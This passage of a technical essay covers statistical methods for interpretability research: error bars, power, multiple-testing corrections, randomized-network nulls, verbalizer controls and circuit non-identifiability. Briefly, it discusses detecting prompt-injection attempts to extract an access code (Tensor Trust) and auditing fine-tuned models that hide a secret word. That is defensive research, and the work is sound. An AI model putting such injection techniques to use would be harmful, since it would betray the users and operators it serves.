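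AI agents wrote 20 of the 30 outputs, and all 20 failed the significance check. The other ten were published projects by human researchers, and four of them failed. The 95% interval for the human failure rate is about 17% to 69%, and the ten projects weren't a random sample, so the study is weak evidence of how often human researchers leave out this information.

MechEvalAgent also used a strict scoring rule: it assessed each output three times and counted a single failed run as a failure. If a check wrongly failed a sound output 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, this rule would fail 14% of sound outputs. The rule doesn't explain the significance result, which stayed at 80% when a failure required two failed runs out of three. The reproducibility figure needs more caution because it includes code errors that the AI researchers often fixed a few steps later.

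A result without an error bar may still be true, and only 2 of the 30 outputs failed the check for effect size. But in one case, an error bar would have shown how imprecise the result was. An AI agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the analysis. If those 20 examples were independent, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. The two values are compatible, but the first was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

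Reporting uncertainty takes little extra work. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, gives confidence intervals for its proportions and uses McNemar's test for its comparisons. The same test suits most comparisons between verbalization methods.

### Two methods on the same prompts

Suppose a team tries methods A and B on the same 200 prompts, each with a known answer. Both methods are right on 80 prompts and both are wrong on 46. Only A is right on 44, and only B is right on 30. A scores 62% and B scores 55%, a gap of 7 percentage points.

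McNemar's test uses only the 74 prompts on which one method was right and the other wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 74 ≈ 2.65

which gives a p-value of about 0.10. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, and here that gives 0.13. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare language models on Yiddish, calculates the coin-toss probability directly and also gives about 0.13. None of the three reaches the usual 0.05 threshold.

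The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +15 points. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 200, the interval would widen to about −3 to +17. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both methods, and this shared difficulty cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in variance because it requires no new data. But the paired calculation requires the results for each prompt, which readers can't recover from a paper that reports only the two averages.

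#### How many prompts would have been enough?

A study that gives a p-value of 0.10 may have been too small to detect a difference, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good. A study's power is the probability that it gives a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. With 200 prompts and a true gap of 7 points, the power is about 37%, so a team that ran this study would miss the gap more often than not.

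Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts this takes:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two methods' scores on a prompt. The constant 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 from the 80% target. In the example V is about 0.365, so n is about 585, and a slightly more exact formula for McNemar's test gives 590.

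Because δ is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. The table assumes that exactly one method is right on 37% of prompts, as in the example. The last column applies to a study that runs 60 tests and corrects for multiple testing in the simplest way.

| True gap | Prompts needed, one test | Prompts needed, 60 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70 | 160 |
| 10 points | 290 | 640 |
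| 7 points | 590 | 1,320 |
| 5 points | 1,160 | 2,590 |
| 3 points | 3,220 | 7,190 |

Comparing two methods takes fewer prompts when they disagree less often. If exactly one method were right on only 15% of prompts, about 240 prompts would be enough to detect the 7-point gap. Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap because it scores each answer by its probability instead of marking it right or wrong, which removes some of the noise. Small experiments can detect only large differences. With 15 questions, the comparison of an activation oracle with a text reader could have detected only a true gap of over 40 points.

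Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the 200-prompt study, the observed gap must be at least about 8.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 7 points, every significant result exaggerates it. When studies are small and authors mostly publish their significant results, the literature will therefore tend to overstate how much better one method is than another.

### Sixty tests at once

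Interpretability studies usually run more than one test. A team that tries 3 methods at 4 layers on 5 concepts runs 60 tests. If there is nothing to find, each test has a 5% chance of coming out significant at the 0.05 level, so the team should expect about three false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it makes real effects much harder to detect, as the last column of the table shows. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

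A team looking for leads may accept a few false ones. It can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k · q / m

where q is the false discovery rate the team will accept. It then keeps the first k results.

Suppose the eight smallest of the 60 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.001, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the team reports eight findings. Bonferroni and Holm both keep two. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% keeps four, because the fourth p-value, 0.003, is below 4 × 0.05/60, or 0.0033, and no later one is below its own limit. (The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, and tests that share prompts don't always qualify.)

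These methods work only if the researchers count every test they ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons, not just the ones a user might want to report. If a paper shows only the best layer, readers can't apply the correction themselves. A team can avoid this problem by choosing the layer and question wording on one set of prompts and testing that choice once on another, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their two versions of each question.

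#### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so a search for the ones related to, say, sentiment will turn up chance correlations. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controls the false discovery rate in such a search with Model-X knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. The copies are correlated with one another and with the originals much as the originals are with one another. The researcher generates them without using the labels, so they show how useful a feature can look by chance.

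Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, ran them through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features. The test then has three steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 features.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative from all 1,024 features, real and synthetic.
3. For each real feature, calculate W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

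If a feature adds nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q set to 0.1, the threshold t was 0.158 and 129 features passed. This means at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

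This improves on picking features that look interpretable, but the 10% is approximate. The guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the features' true distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve. Sparse autoencoder features don't follow a bell curve because they are zero most of the time. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can also fail because its signal is weak, or because another feature carries the same information and takes its weight. Strongly negative values of W don't identify "misleading" features, as the paper suggests they do, since useless features produce negative values half the time. The analysis used one layer and one random seed, and the classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is on its own training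 data. A different seed would generate different knockoffs and probably a somewhat different list.

### Ten questions about one story

The calculations so far treat each prompt as an independent piece of evidence. Suppose a benchmark has 50 stories with 10 questions each, much like the questions Bai used to test predictions of unwritten stories. If a method produces a wrong interpretation of a story, several of its answers about that story will probably be wrong, so the 500 answers contain less information than 500 independent ones.

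If the correlation between answers about the same story is ρ and each story has m questions, then N answers are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, this is 500/3.7, or about 135. A score of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, where the usual formula gives 4.

Doubling the number of questions per story adds very little, since 1,000 answers about the same 50 stories are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. Unlimited questions would raise that number to at most 50/0.3, or about 167. Doubling the number of stories instead would raise it from the current 135 to 270. Many verbalization studies collect data in the less useful way, by taking dozens of tokens from each transcript or splitting each explanation into a dozen claims.

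Miller measured the effect of clustering on three tests of language models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for clusters. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. These differences are hard to predict, so a study with grouped items needs to calculate its clustered error. Teams that compare more than two methods can handle pairing and clusters in a single analysis. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects.

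### Prompts, seeds, judges and target models

A confidence interval covers only the things that varied in the study. A different set of prompts would give a different score, and so might a second training run of the verbalizer, another judge model or another target model. If these effects are separate and simply add up, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(prompts)/P + σ²(training runs)/R + σ²(judges)/J + σ²(targets)/T

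where P, R, J and T are the numbers of each. Adding prompts reduces only the first term. Most papers have thousands of prompts and one of everything else, so their intervals can be very narrow while most of the uncertainty is missing from them. (Choices such as the layer or the wording of the question add further variation, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that such pipeline choices account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores.)

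A model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But averaging doesn't reduce the differences between questions, so in another example it can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Miller also advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove the noise, since this changes the behaviour under study and can make questions differ more from one another.

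**Training runs.** Suppose a team trains a verbalizer three times with different random seeds and gets scores of 61%, 66% and 71%. The average is 66%, but with only three runs its 95% interval goes from about 54% to 78%, however many prompts each run used. If the team had trained only one verbalizer with each of two methods, even a tiny p-value would show only that one trained verbalizer beat the other, not that its training method is better, which is the claim researchers usually want to make.

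More data won't cancel out a judge model's errors if they all go in the same direction. If 10% of claims are true, and a judge accepts all of those plus a tenth of the false ones, the measured rate will be 19%, and a larger sample will only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong number. Running the same judge five times, as oakhu and Greenblatt did, reduces random variation but not a bias that all the runs share. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels, or with those of a judge from another developer, can expose the bias.

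**Target models.** The sample size for a claim about language models in general is the number of models tested. For example, Bai's ranking of self-report and activation oracles reverses on another model, which more prompts to the first model could not have revealed. A study of one model can still be useful, but its conclusion should name the model.

### Zero out of 400

A study that finds no effect can also be informative if it had a good chance of detecting one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effect that such a study could look for. Researchers told Claude models that they might inject "thoughts", added a vector for some concept to the activations, and asked whether the model detected anything. Under a strict definition, a trial succeeded only if the model reported the injection, named the concept, did so before its own text could reveal the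 concept, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

An independent researcher tried the same experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model. The experiment covered two concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five injection strengths and two prompt versions, with 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and none of the 80 control trials without an injection produced a false report.

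If the true success rate were r, the chance of no successes in 400 independent trials would be (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%, so we can be 95% confident that the success rate in this set-up is below about 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. This null result is much stronger than the 7-point gap with a p-value of 0.10, whose confidence interval still included a difference of 15 points.

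But the bound applies to the average over all settings. Claude's results suggest that the effect may need exactly the right strength and prompt, and each concept had only 20 trials at any given combination of the two. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a success rate as high as 14%.

Two concepts are also a very small sample. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, and detection averaged about 66% for the easier half and 9% for the harder half. A gap that large implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between trials with the same concept. If detection varied as much between concepts in Llama, 400 trials on two concepts would provide only about as much evidence about concepts in general as six independent trials.

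Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and did find an effect. Counting only coherent replies, the model reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of trials, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Both rates were highest for injections at layer 30. The independent researcher had used layer 84 and also checked layers 70, 90 and 100.

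The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate was lowest at layer 70 and their naming rate was lowest at layer 80, so the independent researcher's null result comes from a region where they also found little. They also scored replies more leniently, with a judge that accepted related concepts. The independent researcher had compressed Llama's weights to save memory and acknowledged that this could have affected the result, but tentatively concluded that introspection depends on Anthropic's particular training. The null result can't support that conclusion, because it provides no evidence about other models and too little about Llama at other layers.

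Changing only the prompt can turn a null result into a large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A team using only the default prompt could have run thousands of trials and still reported a sensitivity close to zero, which would have been correct but misleading.

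### When a significant result is trivial or mislabelled

A large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. In the comparison of methods A and B, with 20,000 prompts, a gap of 1 point would have a p-value of about 0.02. Whether 1 point matters depends on the use, so researchers should decide on the smallest difference that would matter before they collect the data, then check whether the confidence interval lies above it.

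The quantity tested may also differ from the one that matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines features that researchers select for varying with a model's behaviour. For a task that included the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a selection method with Benjamini–Hochberg correction picked 39 features of Gemma 2 9B. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this extreme example after the fact to show the contrast.

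They found similar results across four pairs of models and autoencoders. A calculation based on the model's gradients (which measure how its output responds to small changes in the activations) correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on the features' correlation with the output were right in only 17% to 35%. A feature can therefore pass a strict correction for multiple tests and still be nearly useless for controlling the model, because the test measures only correlation.

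The introspection experiments show how a statistically sound result can be misinterpreted. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the injection test on several open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injection when there was one and very rarely when there wasn't, so they clearly responded to something. The researchers then added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injection here too. When Llama could also answer "textual manipulation", it did little better than chance at telling the conditions apart.

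The original experiment compared injection with no injection, so its p-value supports the claim that the model detects something unusual. The stronger claim, that the model monitors its own activations, needs the third condition. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar problem with yes-or-no answers. Under injection at layer 30, their Qwen model answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, and they argue that a real effect remains at some layers. At many others, it was as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection, although it had no evidence about that model.

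Running more trials of the original experiment would have lowered the p-value but would not have revealed either problem, because the control trials contained no injection.

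## Would the same analysis find the result in a randomized network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

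*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names a wider problem after the salmon: researchers can analyze a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its simplest example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of the learned ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activation patterns correlated with whether the sentence was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as it did for the fish. In the harder cases, the effect remains after any such correction because it is large compared with chance, but it is no larger than the effect the same analysis finds in a randomized network.

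For example, suppose a probe sorts sentences into positive and negative with 70% accuracy. With 1,000 sentences, that is more than 12 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. But the sentences contain words such as "awful", and even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with negative sentences. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that information about sentiment is in the activations, but not that the network learned anything about sentiment.

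### The test

The paper's remedy is to replace chance with scrambled copies of the network:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Run the analysis on the real network and record the statistic.
3. Make B scrambled copies, each with the same architecture but new random weights.
4. Rerun the whole analysis on every copy. This includes training a new probe and repeating any search for the best layer.
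5. Compute the p-value from the number of copies that did at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of scrambled copies at least as good) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real network. If training made no difference to the statistic, the real network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the copies' scores. It would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1, a network that outscored every copy would get a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of copies can justify.

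With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If one copy does as well as the real network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

According to the paper, no dead-salmon artefact can remain when the copies are fully random. This is slightly too strong, because a random network would still pass a threshold of 0.05 about one time in twenty. Testing several layers separately also brings back the multiple comparisons problem. The version of BERT in the paper has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each copy needs only one test, so it requires fewer copies.

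### Sentiment, grammar and geography

The paper applied the test to three probing experiments, with 100 scrambled copies in each.

In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the average activation at each layer of BERT. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the scrambled copies. BERT's advantage over the copies grew towards the later layers, so it may well have learned something about sentiment, but the probe results don't establish that. A comparison with guessing alone would have suggested a strong finding at every layer.

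The second experiment used a probe to predict the part of speech, such as noun or verb, of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the scrambled copies. The other layers also contain this information, but the test measures how much training adds. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a network that just keeps words distinct gives a probe most of the information it needs.

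The third experiment repeated a well-known search for a map of the world inside a model. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small open model. This time the copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), and only the later layers were random. R² measured the fraction of the variance in location that the probes explained.

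The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, this small improvement put the trained model about 25 standard deviations above the scrambled copies, because the copies all scored nearly the same. The model did learn something about geography in its layers, but a large part of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

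This conclusion depends on the randomized copies having kept the trained embeddings. If the embeddings had been random too, the trained model would have looked much better by comparison, and the test couldn't have separated what the layers add from what the embeddings contain. The paper lists other nulls for other purposes, such as scrambling a single block of layers or using a partly trained model. It also calls beating a randomized network a low bar, partly because several incompatible explanations may all clear it.

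### Readable features in random networks

Unlike a probe, which tests for a property that researchers chose in advance, a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether random networks also yield readable features, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on several randomized versions of it: one with entirely new weights, one that kept the trained embeddings, and one from before training. As a further control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a stable representation.

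They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from snippets of text that activated it. To score the description, the same model judged whether the marked tokens in a snippet activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the AUC for this task was similar for trained and randomized versions, while the control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower.

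This labelling pipeline partly explains the result. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, and its description is easy to score. Random networks produce many such features because they give each token a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract. In the randomized models, the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference the score doesn't measure.

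I think this result is more about the score than about sparse autoencoders. A "file" feature in a random network correctly describes what that network does with the word, but it would be a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence that the features reflect something learned. In some settings, trained and random networks are easy to tell apart. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and a chess study in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models.

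*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model, by freezing one part of it at random values and training the rest. When a classifier used the five best features together, the partly frozen autoencoders scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones. High scores on that test are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's own concepts.

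### Nulls for a verbalizer

Scrambling the target model works less well for verbalizers. A verbalizer trained on the real model has never received activations from a scrambled one and would probably produce nonsense, so beating that null would prove little. To rerun the whole analysis, researchers would have to train a new verbalizer for each scrambled copy. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B in about 10 GPU-hours, so 20 copies would take about 200, which is feasible. For an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, the reward-based stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 GPUs, so 20 copies would occupy those GPUs for a month. A scrambled model also can't hold a conversation, so it has no behaviour of interest to explain.

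It's much cheaper to keep the trained verbalizer and change what it receives. The table gives four ways to do this.

| Null condition | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | The question alone produces the answer | Any activation would produce the same answer |
| Activations from another prompt | The statement would fit almost any prompt | The verbalizer recovers the text of this prompt |
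| Rotated activations | The verbalizer reacts to receiving a vector, whatever its direction | The verbalizer recovers the text of this prompt |
| Same prompt, but a target without the trait | The prompt and the verbalizer's own knowledge explain the result | The targets differ in some other way that suggests the trait |

#### Removing the activations

The secret-word test doesn't require running the first null. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that without activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 secret words, so its answers can be right at most 5% of the time. All four oracles in that study did better. The same limit applies to the original test, so the oracle's 21% there must have depended on its activations.

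Most questions have no such ceiling. When asked about evaluation awareness, Bai's oracle appeared to base its answer on its own prompt rather than the target's situation. Running it with bare question marks and no activations would have tested this. If it had still called an evaluation likely, the answer could not have come from the target. The scoring rule in *SelfIE* makes a similar comparison for each word by subtracting the word's probability without the activation. However, an oracle trained always to receive activations may behave oddly without them, so a change in its answer could come from the unfamiliar input.

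Karvonen and colleagues' main comparisons vary the oracle's training but not the activations, so they can't distinguish better reading of the activations from better guessing.

#### Borrowing activations from elsewhere

In the second null, researchers give the verbalizer its usual kind of input, activations from prompt A, but score its description against prompt B. A vague description, such as "the model is uncertain about its calculations", will score nearly as well on the wrong maths problem as on the right one. Denamganaï's comparison with mismatched text was a version of this null.

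In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran NLAs on every token of transcripts from several datasets and had a judge decide whether each explanation was about the threat an auditor would be looking for. On Tensor Trust, a set of attempts to make a model give up an access code, the judge accepted the explanations for 68% to 86% of tokens, depending on the model. For all four models, however, the rate was lower inside the attack than outside it, so the high rates are not good evidence of detection. The prompts include an instruction to protect the code, and the judge also accepted explanations that described a model following that instruction. On another dataset, where the attack was hidden inside ordinary data, the rate was 13 to 66 times higher inside the attack than outside.

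A related null uses only part of the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words from an analogy and checks whether the verbalizer names the fourth. The verbalizer might name it merely because it is associated with the third word. The paper therefore verbalized the third word on its own and reported results separately for analogies where this never produced the fourth. In those analogies, the verbalizer still recovered the fourth word from the combination.

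#### Rotating and shuffling

To rotate activations, researchers multiply each one by the same random orthogonal matrix Q. This preserves the length of every activation and the angles between them, but each one now points in a direction that means nothing to the verbalizer. The null is useless for a linear probe trained afterwards, because

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

so whatever a probe with weights w could find in h, a new probe with weights Qw can find in Qh. A verbalizer that has already been trained can't adapt in this way.

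Activations can be shuffled in several ways. Shuffling the order of a prompt's activations leaves each one intact, so it tests only whether an oracle uses their order. Shuffling the numbers within each activation destroys its direction, much as rotation does.

Verbalizer studies seldom report either null, although a few make a similar comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the describer once on correct summaries and once on randomly reassigned ones, and measured how much better it learned the correct ones. They used this difference to choose how strongly to insert activations, not to check a finding.

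They also used a random vector as a control for steering. In one experiment they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. This is useful evidence, but a random vector is a weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. A vector made from an unrelated edit is a stricter control. In the mathematics experiment by oakhu and Greenblatt, vectors from other problems corrected almost as many answers as the matching vectors did.

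Tests of self-report need a different design, because a model can't answer questions with its activations removed. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activation values to zero, could simply make a model more likely to choose the word "dropout", or whichever option comes first. To check for this, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applied the disturbances from its original test to two Qwen models while asking them to choose between 51 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". If the answers shifted in the same way for these pairs, the original result would reflect a bias in answering.

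#### Holding the text constant

A verbalizer could beat all of the nulls so far by recovering the prompt, so none of them excludes text inversion. One way to address this is a text-only baseline, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes an unusually thorough one. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either a text or NLA explanations of four to eight random tokens from it, and asked it to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. They phrased the request in 32 ways, and Qwen did better with the explanations for almost every phrasing.

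This suggests that the activations contain something Qwen can't report when it reads the text. But the describer, unlike the text reader, was trained to imitate summaries, and may have learned from them to point out such attributes. A fairer baseline would train a second copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the explanations, so an auditor with a strong model to read the text wouldn't need the NLA to learn these facts about the author.

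The fourth null controls for text inversion better, because the text is the same in both conditions. Li and colleagues used a form of it in their reverse test, and the verbalizers did no worse on average when the target had never learned the invented biographies.

Torrielli and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result with fine-tuned models that hide a word. They made three versions of each of four base models, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and the NLAs had been trained only on the base models. The explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another version's word at 2.8% at most. Because the prompts were identical, recovering their text could not produce different words for different versions.

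Those percentages come from thousands of tokens but only 12 fine-tuned models. The p-value can still be small. For each base model, there are six ways to match the three hidden words to the three fine-tuned versions, and the correct matching fitted best for all four base models. If the explanations were unrelated to the hidden words, this would happen with probability (1/6)⁴, or about 0.0008.

This null requires a suitable second target. The ideal one is another version of the model that was given a different secret through the same kind of fine-tuning. Auditors have no such version when a trait arises in ordinary training. The closest substitute is usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model, but it differs in many other ways, any of which could explain a change in the verbalizer's output.

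## Why do reasonable analysis choices give different explanations?

An explanation that beats every randomized copy of a network reflects something the network learned, but a different explanation might fit just as well. This problem also affects tools other than verbalizers, and researchers have measured it best in circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components and connections that produces some behaviour. A circuit is easier to test than a verbalizer's sentence because researchers can switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

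### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

The four possible circuits from components A and B are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test one, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0 and compares the output with the real model's. The researcher can also force a single component to 1. Forcing a component outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output, because that component stays at 0.

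| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits match the model perfectly on the ordinary test, shown in the first two columns. More data can't distinguish between them, because these columns already cover every possible input.

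Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. When a model has two components, A and B, and either is enough on its own, this rule excludes the circuit containing both, which is the only complete description. It also doesn't favor A alone over B alone, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, and any rule that treats the two components alike must therefore rate them equally.

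Forcing single components to 1 does distinguish the three circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the model's real output becomes 1, but circuit B still gives 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out circuit A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the model in every case.

The explanation can depend on the kind of intervention. When X is 1, components A and B both carry the signal, so switching off either one alone doesn't change the output. A researcher who only switched off one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

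### Non-identifiability and three other errors

The example shows non-identifiability, the situation in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. To define it exactly, let q be a question about the model, such as what it outputs when A is forced to 1. Let D measure how far an explanation's answer is from the model's. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

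The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. This depends on the model, the questions and the allowed explanations. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out some of these perfect explanations but can't add new ones. If several remain, the researcher should report all of them, in this case by saying that either pathway is enough to produce the output.

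In the example, we know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how common non-identifiability is, meaning that more than one explanation fits the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's internal causes and effects.

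*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists non-identifiability as one of four kinds of error:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings | A verbalizer flags 12 of 40 prompts, and another 40 could give a very different count |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | A researcher allows only ten connections for a behaviour that needs hundreds |
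| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Circuit A and circuit B |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can predict sentiment from activations, and the researcher concludes that the model computes sentiment |

A larger sample reduces only the first of the four errors, and randomized-network nulls help mainly with the fourth. The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its source. Probes and sparse autoencoders are often so flexible that many versions fit the data, so restricting the allowed explanations helps. In circuit discovery, the source is more often redundant pathways in the model itself, as in the example, so asking more questions helps.

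### Several circuits in one language model

The same thing happens in real language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to", the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom". The researchers found one circuit, then searched for another while penalizing the reuse of connections from the first.

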